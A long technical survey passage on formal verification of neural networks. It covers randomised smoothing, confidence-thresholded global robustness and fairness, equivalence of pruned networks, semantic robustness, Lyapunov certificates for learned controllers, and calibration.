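Even 138 million parameters is small beside current models. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals, at the cost of certifying a different classifier. It starts from any classifier $h$ and defines a smoothed classifier $g$, where $g(x)$ is the label that $h$ gives most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs $x$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if $h$ gives this label with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ keeps the same label for every input within the Euclidean distance

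$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the input by a distance $r$ shifts the cloud of noisy inputs by $r$. In the worst case, that shift lowers the label's probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < R$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58.

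The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the user runs $h$ on many noisy copies of $x$ and computes a lower confidence limit for $p$. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the 99.9% limit is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 4.3σ. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

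The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size as long as repeated runs are practical. However, the radius is small for large images. VGG-16 takes 150,528 input values, and changing each by one step of brightness moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$, whereas 100,000 unanimous samples at $\sigma = 0.25$ certify only about 0.95. More noise would extend the radius but also make the images harder to recognise. Because the certificate does not apply to $h$, the deployed system must also use $g$, which runs the network many times per frame.

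The probability $p$ that the answer stays the same under noise is useful in its own right, and VNN-LIB cannot express it. If the sensor's noise is Gaussian, an engineer can estimate $p$ and set a requirement on it directly.

### Why plain global robustness fails

A certificate at one image covers only inputs near that image. The obvious extension is to require the same thing everywhere:

$$\forall x, x':\; \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

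This is global robustness of labels, and no classifier that assigns more than one label on a connected input space can satisfy it. Suppose $f$ labels the input $a$ "obstacle" and the input $b$ "clear". Since the space is connected, there is a chain of inputs $z_0 = a, z_1, \dots, z_n = b$ in which each lies within $\epsilon$ of the next. The label changes somewhere along the chain, so some $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$ have different labels despite being within $\epsilon$ of each other, which violates the formula.

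Making $\epsilon$ smaller only makes the chain longer. For 8-bit images and $\epsilon = 1/255$, 255 steps are enough to get from any image to any other. Training cannot fix this, because the fault is in the specification.

The argument depends on labels, which change abruptly. A requirement that close inputs get close scores avoids the problem because small changes in score can add up along the chain. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) gives one such requirement, which limits the change in each output to a constant multiple of the change in the input. A braking network's confidence could meet this requirement, but the controller would still switch abruptly from light to hard braking at some threshold, and two nearly identical frames on either side of it would get different responses.

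Categorical inputs also avoid the problem, although this does not help with images. If an applicant's employment status is either "employed" or "unemployed", with no values in between, the input space splits into separate parts, and the labels can differ between them. According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier verifiers of global fairness relied on this.

### Agreement above a confidence threshold

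The repair that Athavale and colleagues propose lets labels change wherever the network is unsure:

$$\forall x, x':\; \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \;\wedge\; \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

Here $\mathrm{conf}$ is the confidence in the predicted label and $\kappa$ is a threshold. In their version, each input feature has its own tolerance. The property now allows the chain from "obstacle" to "clear" as long as both inputs at the step where the label changes have confidence of at most $\kappa$. It therefore requires a band of low confidence between any two labels.

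This is a 2-safety property, so the verifier runs on two copies of the network and searches for a counterexample:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \;\wedge\; \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \kappa \;\wedge\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) \ne \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

Their solver, Marabou, has no operation that returns the label with the highest score, so they run a separate set of queries for each label $i$. These check whether $i$ can have the highest score in one copy while another label scores higher in the other.

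Confidence is harder to encode. Networks usually compute it with the softmax function, which turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Marabou accepts only piecewise linear functions. Athavale and colleagues therefore approximate softmax with a maximum and a curve made of 35 straight segments. For $n$ labels, the approximation can understate the confidence by up to

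$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}$$

plus a small error from the segments. To certify a network at the threshold $\kappa$, they subtract this error and prove the property at the lower threshold. The error is zero for two labels, about 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. For ten labels it reaches 0.5. Since the soundness proof also needs the approximate confidence to exceed one half, no threshold below 1 is then left to certify.

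The four networks tested had up to 50 neurons and were trained on tables of personal data. The German Credit network, which sorts applicants into good and bad risks, had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and was provably robust above 0.75. The other three networks predict whether a person earns over $50,000 (Adult), law students' bar exam results, and reoffending (COMPAS). They were provably robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

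The same query checks fairness when given a different condition on the pair of inputs. For COMPAS, Marabou found two people who differed in ethnicity and got different labels, one of them with confidence 0.969. It took nearly three hours to prove that no such pair exists above confidence 0.999. The softmax error left the range between those two values undecided.

I think the robustness experiments show that the encoding works on small networks, but are poor evidence that a useful network can have the property. With two labels, confidence is the larger of two numbers that sum to 1, so it exceeds 0.5 except at an exact tie. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the repaired property is therefore practically the same as the plain one, and by the chain argument a network can satisfy it only by giving a single label throughout each connected part of the input space. The Adult network has two labels, and Athavale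 and colleagues report it as robust above 0.5. If that holds for thresholds close to 0.5, the network makes hardly any use of its continuous inputs. Its accuracy of 77% is consistent with this, because about three quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so always answering "no" would be about as accurate. The German Credit network's accuracy was 71%, and 70% of the applicants are good risks.

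A network whose confidence never exceeds $\kappa$ also satisfies the property, even if its predictions are unstable, as Athavale and colleagues acknowledge. Alongside the proof, a team should therefore report how many realistic inputs the network classifies with confidence above $\kappa$. Calibration, a separate property, measures how well that confidence matches the network's accuracy.

### A network and its compressed copy

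Engineers often prune a network after testing it, removing weights so that it runs faster, and then want to know whether the tests still count. This is a stability question in which the input stays fixed and the network changes. Teuber and colleagues discuss two ways to state it for an original network $f_1$ and a new one $f_2$. They are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if

$$\|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

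for every $x$ in the set, and Top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same label. Neither property implies the other. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as ordinary verification.

Top-1 equivalence over a large region has much the same problem as global robustness. Pruning nearly always moves the boundary between two labels a little, so the original and pruned networks give different labels to inputs between the old boundary and the new one. Teuber and colleagues apply the same fix, requiring agreement only where the original network's confidence is at least $\delta$. They use the original's confidence because the team has already tested that network.

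For the proof, they track the difference between the networks layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its input by $W_1$ in the original and by $W_2$ in the copy, and the inputs to that layer are $u$ and $v$, then

$$W_1 u - W_2 v = W_1(u - v) + (W_1 - W_2)\,v$$

Both terms on the right are small when the networks are similar. For example, if $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = 0.99$ and the shared input is between −1 and 1, computing interval bounds for each network separately limits the difference only to 1.99, while the formula limits it to 0.01.

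Tight bounds on the difference do not help with plain Top-1 equivalence. Suppose pruning changes no margin by more than 2. If the original's margin is barely above zero, the copy's margin could be almost −2, so nothing follows about its label. A confidence threshold changes this, because Teuber and colleagues show that confidence of at least $\delta$ implies a margin of at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

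For $\delta = 0.9$ this is about 2.2. A margin of 2.2 that changes by at most 2 stays positive, so the copy must assign the same label. The inequality also replaces the 35-segment approximation of softmax with a linear condition and is more precise. For ten labels and a threshold of 0.99, inputs with confidence as low as 0.917 can satisfy it, an error of 0.07, compared with the 0.5 above.

The tool VeryDiff proved more equivalences between neural networks than α,β-CROWN did. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive, VeryDiff proved 77 confidence-based equivalences and α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff was typically over 300 times faster on the queries both could prove. On pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 352 cases of ε-equivalence and α,β-CROWN proved 175, but α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff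 found 62.

These guarantees vary widely in strength. For three of the particle networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the original network's confidence was at least 0.9999999, a guarantee that Teuber and colleagues call extremely limited. They expect the advantage to shrink as the two networks' weights diverge, for example after heavy retraining.

### Inputs with the same meaning

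All of the properties so far define closeness as a distance between arrays of numbers. We want stability because inputs with the same meaning should get the same answer, but a norm ball around an input is not the set of inputs that share its meaning.

The ball leaves out many inputs on which the prediction should stay the same. Shifting the camera's picture sideways by one pixel does not change the scene, but it changes pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 1/255 or even 8/255, so a proof for a ball of either radius does not cover the shifted picture.

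The ball can also contain inputs that should get a different output. For example, the pixels of a pedestrian in a grey coat at dusk might differ from those of the road behind by at most eight steps of brightness. The ball of radius 8/255 around that picture then includes a picture of an empty road, and local robustness requires the network to report an obstacle in both. Teuber and colleagues cite criticism that balls around data points need not be meaningful specifications.

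Norm balls still have some use. If changing the brightness by one step changes a label, something is wrong with the network, however meaning is defined. But a larger radius is not always a better requirement, and passing at a small radius is weak evidence of stability on the road.

Semantic robustness measures distance between scenes instead. Let $s$ be a list of facts about a scene, such as the car's position, the angle of the camera and the light, and let $R$ be a rendering model that turns $s$ into an image. The requirement is

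$$\forall s':\; \|s - s'\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(R(s'))) = \mathrm{class}(f(R(s)))$$

If $R$ is a neural network, a verifier can treat $R$ and $f$ as one larger network. The property is then ordinary local robustness with respect to $s$.

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks take this form or something close to it. One joins a digit classifier to a generative model that slants the digits, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 65 of its 72 queries and refuted the other 7. Another, close to the braking example, uses a generator to draw a camera image with a vehicle at a given distance ahead and a second network to estimate the distance from the image. The property requires the two distances to agree within a tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 9 of the 21 queries and refuted the other 12. The joined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs (the distance and four numbers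 that control the surroundings). With so few inputs, splitting the input range is practical, so a semantic requirement can be easier to check than one on pixels.

MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, renders images from dense three-dimensional scans of rooms and tests whether a small camera movement changes the predicted label. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The verifier receives a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, rather than the renderer itself. A proof for the box covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces.

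Text has no renderer, so the developers of the benchmark for the sentence classifiers mentioned earlier generated misspellings and paraphrases of each sentence instead, some of them with a language model. They converted these variants into points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around each sentence's points. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same throughout 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. The counterexamples are points in the space and may not correspond to any sentence.

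These proofs all depend on the model that generates the variations. If the generator never learned to render low sun on a wet road, a proof about its images does not cover that situation, however large $\epsilon$ is. The generator may also render a scene incorrectly, such as placing a vehicle at 20 metres when the input was 15, and a counterexample may then reveal a fault in the generator rather than in the network under test. To apply the proof to a real camera, an engineer also needs the claim that for every real image in the situations of interest, some $s$ makes the generator produce that image or one very like it.

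That claim is about the world, so nobody can prove it by analysing the two networks. An engineer can weaken it by also allowing each pixel of the rendered image to vary by up to $\eta$, so that the renderer has to be right only to within $\eta$. This puts a small norm ball back around every rendered image, and the engineer has to set $\eta$ by comparing renderings with photographs.

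## Stability of a control loop with a learned controller

Whether a control loop settles after a small disturbance depends on the plant (the physical system under control) as much as on the controller network, so a network that responds smoothly to every change in its input can still destabilize the machine.

A plant whose state is a single number is enough to separate this from robustness. Let $x$ be the deviation from a target speed, and suppose that without control it grows by 20% per step:

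$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$$

Suppose a deviation $x$ becomes $1.2x + u$ at the next step, where $u$ is the controller's output. A controller that always outputs $u = 0$ is perfectly robust, since no change in its input alters its output, yet any nonzero deviation grows without limit. Another controller outputs $-0.7x$ when $|x| < 1$ and $-1.7x$ otherwise. The next state is then $0.5x$ or $-0.5x$, so the loop is stable, with the deviation halving at every step from any starting point. But this controller is not robust, because its output jumps from about −0.7 to −1.7 at $x = 1$, so two almost identical readings can produce very different commands.

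### Lyapunov's conditions

Let $g$ be the function that gives the next state of the whole loop, controller included. An equilibrium is a state $x^*$ that the loop never leaves, so $g(x^*) = x^*$. The textbook definition of asymptotic stability, given for example in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), has two parts. First, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a $\delta > 0$ such that a loop starting within $\delta$ of $x^*$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of it forever. Second, a loop that starts close enough to $x^*$ must converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to $x^*$.

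Neither part fits in a network query. The first alternates "for every" with "there exists", and the second concerns the limit of an infinite trace. A method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 replaces both with a condition on a single step. It uses a function $V$, now called a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, rather like an energy. For a region $S$ the conditions are

$$V(x^*) = 0 \;\wedge\; \forall x \in S,\ x \ne x^*:\; V(x) > 0 \,\wedge\, V(g(x)) < V(x)$$

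Suppose $V$ and $g$ are continuous, and $S$ is a closed and bounded set that contains $x^*$. If no trajectory starting in $S$ ever leaves it, then every such trajectory converges to $x^*$.

### A loop small enough to check by hand

Real actuators have limits. Suppose the controller computes $-0.7x$ and clips it to the range −0.35 to 0.35. Two ReLU neurons are enough for this:

$$u = 0.35 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7x + 0.35) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7x - 0.35)$$

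Take $V = x^2$. While $|x| \le 0.5$, the next state is $0.5x$ and $V$ changes by $-0.75x^2$. Above 0.5, the next state is $1.2x - 0.35$ and the change in $V$ is

$$(1.2x - 0.35)^2 - x^2 = (0.2x - 0.35)(2.2x - 0.35)$$

The second factor is positive here, and the first is negative until $x = 1.75$. Negative states mirror positive ones, so $V$ falls exactly when $x$ is nonzero and between −1.75 and 1.75. A loop started at 1.7 goes to 1.69, then 1.678, and is below 0.5 after 18 steps. A loop started at 1.8 goes to 1.81, then 1.822, and never returns. The region of attraction is exactly the interval between −1.75 and 1.75. The controller's robustness does not indicate where that boundary lies, because its output changes by at most 0.7 times the change in its input on both sides of 1.75.

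A verifier needs a box of inputs to search, and nobody knows in advance where $V$ falls. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box. With a box from −2 to 2 that check fails at 1.8, even though most of the box is fine. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, proposed a weaker requirement for a box $B$:

$$\forall x \in B:\; V(x) \ge \rho \;\vee\; \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \,\wedge\, g(x) \in B\big)$$

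From every state in the box $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$, $V$ must fall by at least the fraction $\kappa$ and the next state must stay in $B$. If the formula holds and $V$ is positive away from the equilibrium, all of these states lie in the region of attraction.

For the clipped controller, take $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\rho = 2.89$, which covers $|x| < 1.7$. The verifier searches for a counterexample:

$$|x| \le 2 \;\wedge\; x^2 < 2.89 \;\wedge\; \big(g(x)^2 > 0.99\,x^2 \,\vee\, |g(x)| > 2\big)$$

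No counterexample exists for the original $\rho$. If the engineer raises $\rho$ to 3.24, to cover $|x| < 1.8$, the verifier can return the counterexample $x = 1.78$, whose next state, 1.786, is farther from zero. Requiring faster convergence also shrinks the provable region. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the largest such region is about $|x| < 1.39$.

A check may fail on a stable loop because $V$ is unsuitable. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a two-variable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, even though all its trajectories converge to the origin.

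### Training the certificate with the controller

For a drone, nobody knows a good $V$ in advance, so researchers often train a second network to supply one. Yang and colleagues build it as

$$V(x) = |\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)| + \|(\epsilon I + R^\top R)(x - x^*)\|_1$$

where $\phi$ is a network, $R$ a trainable matrix and $\epsilon$ a small positive number. The first term is never negative and the second is zero only at $x^*$, so $V$ meets the first two Lyapunov conditions whatever the weights are. They also shift the controller's output so that at $x^*$ it is exactly the command that holds the machine there. Only the decrease and the staying in the box remain to be proved.

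The training is counterexample-guided. A gradient search looks for states in the box that violate the formula, the training program adjusts both networks to remove those violations, and the search starts again. When the search finds no more violations, α,β-CROWN tries to prove the formula over the whole box by computing bounds and splitting the problem into smaller cases. The search takes little enough compute to run thousands of times, and the proof has to run only once, at the end.

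Networks trained this way may satisfy the formula and still be slow to verify, because training did not use the verifier's bounds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the bounds themselves in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Their program divides the box into subregions, computes an upper bound on the worst violation in each, and adjusts the weights to lower those bounds. It splits difficult subregions during training and passes the final subdivision to the verifier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, explains that training on the bounds is possible because they come from ordinary matrix operations, which a program can differentiate with respect to the weights.

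Both kinds of training need an extra term that rewards a large region. Without it, training could satisfy the formula with a $V$ that exceeds $\rho$ almost everywhere, and the guarantee would then cover hardly any states. A claim that a controller is "verified stable" therefore means little unless the size of the region is also given.

### Sizes and run times

Shi and colleagues compared their results with those of Yang and colleagues. The table gives volumes in the units of each system's state variables, and its last column is the certified volume divided by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues searched.

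| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues: time, volume | Shi and colleagues: time, volume | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | none | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | none | 16 s, 47 | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 | 1% |
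| Quadrotor without direct state readings | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

The small shares are less concerning than they look, because volume falls much faster than width in many dimensions. Shrinking the six-dimensional box to 46% of its width in every direction leaves 1% of its volume. The times exclude training, which took Shi and colleagues 1.5 hours for the first quadrotor and 2 hours for the second. The times also depend on reusing the subdivision from training. Without it, the last proof was unfinished after 12 hours, and even with it the verifier went through 2.7 billion subregions.

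These systems move in discrete steps. In continuous time, the decrease condition becomes $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0$, where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, and the verifier has to bound a product of two nonlinear functions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended α,β-CROWN to bound this product. Verifying a two-variable oscillator took 3.9 seconds, against almost 11 hours with dReal, an established solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. Verifying the cart and pole took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer.

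Their evidence is weaker for systems with more than four variables. For the six-variable quadrotor, they proved, using 58 hours of computing, that the state cannot leave a certain set, but not that it converges. For a twelve-variable quadrotor, they simulated over a million trajectories, all of which converged, but a longer gradient search still often found states where $V$ does not decrease. The simulations are decent evidence, but not proof, that the controller works, and its $V$ is not a valid certificate.

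Other methods may scale differently. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) verified a ten-variable quadrotor model for contraction, a property under which any two trajectories approach each other. Training took under ten minutes. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, so Yarbrough and colleagues listed the regions and checked each one separately, which left them only the plant's own nonlinearity to bound. They also proved that checking a Lyapunov function of this kind is coNP-complete, like ordinary network verification.

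### Near the equilibrium

The decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, so the usual method of splitting the region and bounding each piece fails there. In the scalar loop, interval bounds on the piece from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ put $V(g(x))$ between 0 and $0.25\delta^2$ and $V(x)$ between 0 and $\delta^2$. These bounds allow $V$ to increase by up to $0.25\delta^2$, which is positive however small $\delta$ is. A piece from $a$ to $b$ on one side of zero passes if $b < 2a$. Nine such pieces reach from 0.5 down to 0.001, but no finite number reaches zero.

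One remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, do this and note that, under suitable conditions, the result is practical stability (the state gets close to the equilibrium and stays close) rather than asymptotic stability. The shape of the omitted set matters too. Li et al. (2025) omit the states with $V(x) \le c_1$ rather than a rectangle. Since $V$ decreases along trajectories just outside that set, a continuous trajectory that enters it cannot leave. In discrete time, a state could jump out in one step, so the engineer has to rule that out separately.

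The introductory Lyapunov check in the tutorial by Li and colleagues instead includes a tolerance, requiring only that $V(g(x)) \le 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}$. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that $V$ eventually falls to about $10^{-5}$, but not that it falls further. With $V = x^2$, the final deviation is at most about 0.003, which most machines would tolerate.

Full asymptotic stability is still provable if algebra covers the region that the verifier can't. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) uses an analytic bound inside a small ball and a solver on the shell around it. In the scalar loop, the ball can be $|x| \le 0.5$, where the next state is exactly $0.5x$ and one line of algebra is enough. The verifier then handles only $|x|$ from 0.5 to 1.7.

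Omitting the neighbourhood can also hide a mistake. If the controller outputs $-0.7x + 0.01$ near zero, the loop settles at 0.02 instead of 0, but a check that omits $|x| < 0.03$ still passes. Li and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that two earlier continuous-time methods mishandled the controller's output at the target state, so the target was not an equilibrium and the claim of convergence to it was unsound.

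### When the premises fail

All of these proofs concern the plant model, and the real plant may differ. If the deviation in the scalar example grows by 30% per step on the real plant, the region of attraction shrinks from 1.75 to about 1.17, and a certificate for $|x| < 1.7$ is false for much of its range. If it grows by 70% or more, the loop doesn't settle even from states next to the equilibrium. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark in which the quadrotor's dynamics are themselves a small ReLU network trained to approximate the usual equations, so a proof applies only to that approximation. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) also fits a network to an unknown plant before checking $V$ with dReal. To apply such a proof to the real plant, an engineer needs a bound on the model's error throughout the region. Measurements at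 finitely many states give such a bound only if the engineer also assumes something about how much the plant can vary between them.

With a bound on the error, the engineer can treat it as a disturbance, like wind. Let $w$ be the disturbance at one step. The tutorial's condition allows $V$ to rise by a known amount $\psi(w)$:

$$V(g(x,w)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) + \psi(w)$$

If $\psi(w)$ never exceeds $\nu$, and $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, a state that starts in the certified region stays there, but it need not converge to the equilibrium. In the scalar loop, if the state starts within 1.5 of the target and the disturbance is at most 0.05 per step, the state eventually stays within about 0.1 of the target. If the disturbance can exceed 0.25 per step, an unfavorable sequence of disturbances can push the state out of the region from any point inside it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through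 Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for a quadrotor in light wind, the decrease can fail only within 0.12 of the equilibrium.

A single gust above the assumed bound voids the guarantee for that step. If the state is still inside the certified region afterwards, the proof applies again from there. Otherwise, the proof does not show whether the machine will return to the region.

A robust controller limits the effect of measurement error on the loop. The clipped controller's output changes by at most 0.7 times the change in its reading, so a sensor error of up to 0.05 acts like a disturbance of up to 0.035, and the loop still settles within about 0.07 of the target. A controller whose output can jump has no such limit, so a tiny sensor error can cause a large change in its command.

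Yang and colleagues also handle controllers that don't receive the full state. Their second quadrotor has only a lidar, which measures distances along six rays, and another network estimates the state from those distances. They add the estimation error to the state variables, doubling their number, and prove that the state and the error both go to zero. The proof covers a wrong initial estimate but not a noisy lidar, because it assumes the readings are an exact function of the state.

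They leave cameras to future work. For the braking car, the exact function would have to turn positions into images, and an engineer would have to bound the error in the distance the network infers from every possible image. Even that bound wouldn't apply when the detector misses the obstacle. The engineer can instead ask how often the detector misses and whether its confidence gives any warning.

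## What calibration is and what kind of property it is

Calibration, the match between confidence and observed frequency, has an exact definition when there are two outcomes. Let $y$ be 1 when an obstacle is present in a frame $x$ and 0 when none is, and let $p(x)$ be the network's confidence that there is one. The network is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

$$\Pr[\,y = 1 \mid p(x) = v\,] = v$$

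The probability comes from the input distribution.

In a simple example, two frames occur equally often. Frame $a$ shows a fairly clear silhouette and frame $b$ a dim smudge. An obstacle is present 90% of the time with $a$ and 30% of the time with $b$. A network that outputs 0.6 for both is perfectly calibrated, because an obstacle is present 60% of the time overall, and so is a network that outputs 0.9 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$.

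*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an equivalent definition, which replaces each true outcome with the toss of a biased coin that lands on "obstacle" with probability $p(x)$. The network is perfectly calibrated exactly when this replacement leaves the joint distribution of confidence and outcome unchanged.

### More than two labels

With several labels, the network outputs a probability $p_j$ for each label $j$. Its prediction $\hat{y}$ is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence $\hat{p}$ is that probability. Three definitions of calibration are in use:

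| Kind | Requirement, for every output value |
|---|---|
| Top-label | $\Pr[y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = v] = v$ |
| Classwise | $\Pr[y = j \mid p_j = v] = v$ for each label $j$ |
| Full | $\Pr[y = j \mid p = u] = u_j$ for each label $j$ and each whole list of probabilities $u$ |

Most published measurements concern top-label calibration, partly because checking each label separately would mean reading a thousand diagrams for a network with a thousand labels. Top-label measurements can miss errors that cancel between labels. If predictions of "pedestrian" at confidence 0.8 are right 70% of the time, and equally common predictions of "vehicle" at 0.8 are right 90% of the time, the network counts as calibrated at that confidence because the average is 80%.

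Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, call classwise calibration the stronger definition. It is stronger for confidences above 0.5, since a label with more than half the probability is always the prediction. Below 0.5 a network can be calibrated classwise and still fail the top-label test. Suppose a network produces these four outputs equally often:

| Output (pedestrian, vehicle, clear) | True frequencies |
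|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |

Each label's probabilities are right on average. For example, "pedestrian" gets 0.4 in two rows, where its true frequencies are 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.4. But only the first row has a top confidence of 0.4, and its prediction is right 50% of the time rather than 40%. Full calibration rules out this mismatch and implies the other two kinds of calibration. The rest of this section uses two outcomes, which are enough to show the difficulties.

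### Accuracy, sharpness and single cases

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and observed frequency:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\Pr[y=1 \mid p(x)] - p(x)\big|$$

The table below compares four networks on frames $a$ and $b$. For accuracy, an output above 0.5 counts as the label "obstacle". The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better.

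| Output for a, b | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 80% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.85, 0.35 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.1525 |
| 1, 0 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The network in the top row always outputs the base rate, the overall frequency of obstacles. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling $a$ from $b$. It lacks sharpness, meaning outputs that separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Most people would prefer the third network, even though it is slightly miscalibrated. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) notes that scores like the Brier score combine calibration with a second term, called refinement, that rewards such separation, which is why the third network gets a better Brier score.

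Emde and colleagues also showed that a real classifier's calibration can get much worse while its accuracy stays the same. They altered images slightly (by at most 2/255) to change a network's confidence without changing its predicted labels, and therefore its accuracy. This raised the ECE of a standard image network from 3.7% to 47.2%. That attack used the true labels, but one that didn't use them still raised the ECE to 25.2%.

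Calibration doesn't guarantee the right probability for a single case. Two calibrated networks can give the same frame $a$ different probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.9, because calibration is checked on average over the frames that receive the same output, and the two networks group the frames differently. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which a network must be calibrated within each of many chosen groups. If $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are among those groups, only the network that outputs 0.9 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$ passes.

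Calibration does provide a guarantee for whoever acts on the confidence. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "no surprises" and "no regrets". Suppose the controller chooses between light and hard braking, with a loss of 6 for braking hard when there is no obstacle and a loss of 4 for braking lightly when there is one. Hard braking is the better choice above a confidence of 0.6, and at 0.6 the two are equally good. With the network that always outputs 0.6, the average loss is 2.4, which is what someone who trusted the confidence would expect, and no other rule based on that output does better. With the network that outputs 0.9 and 0.3, the average loss falls to 0.9. The guarantee covers how the information in the output is used, not how much information the output contains.

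### The same network with a different mix of frames

Suppose the car moves to a city where frame $a$ makes up 80% of what the camera sees, and the probability of an obstacle given each frame stays the same. Obstacles are now present in $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$ of cases. The network that outputs 0.6 for both frames hasn't changed, but its output is now 0.18 below the obstacle rate.

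A formula about only the inputs and outputs of the function $p$ has the same truth value in both cities, because $p$ is the same in both. Since $p$ is calibrated in one city but not the other, no such formula can define calibration, however rich the language. This is a stronger limitation than VNN-LIB's lack of a term for probability.

An engineer cannot avoid choosing a distribution by requiring calibration under all of them, because no network could meet that requirement. If every frame contains an obstacle, the only calibrated output is 1, and if none does, it is 0. A weaker requirement is that the network stay calibrated for every mix of $a$ and $b$ while the rates of 0.9 and 0.3 hold. The network that outputs those rates meets this requirement, but only because it gives the correct probability of an obstacle for each frame.

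### A jump in the calibration error

If the outputs in the original city change slightly, to 0.601 for $a$ and 0.599 for $b$, the network no longer gives the two frames the same value. The definition therefore compares 0.601 with 0.9 and 0.599 with 0.3, and the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.299, although each output moved by only 0.001. Rounding in a different order could produce a similar but smaller difference in the outputs.

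*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ECE is the average distance from the network to one particular calibrated predictor, which keeps the network's grouping of inputs and gives each group its true frequency. The ECE jumps because, once the network's outputs separate $a$ from $b$, that predictor outputs 0.9 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$. The calibrated predictor that outputs 0.6 for both is only 0.001 from the network, but the ECE does not measure the distance to it.

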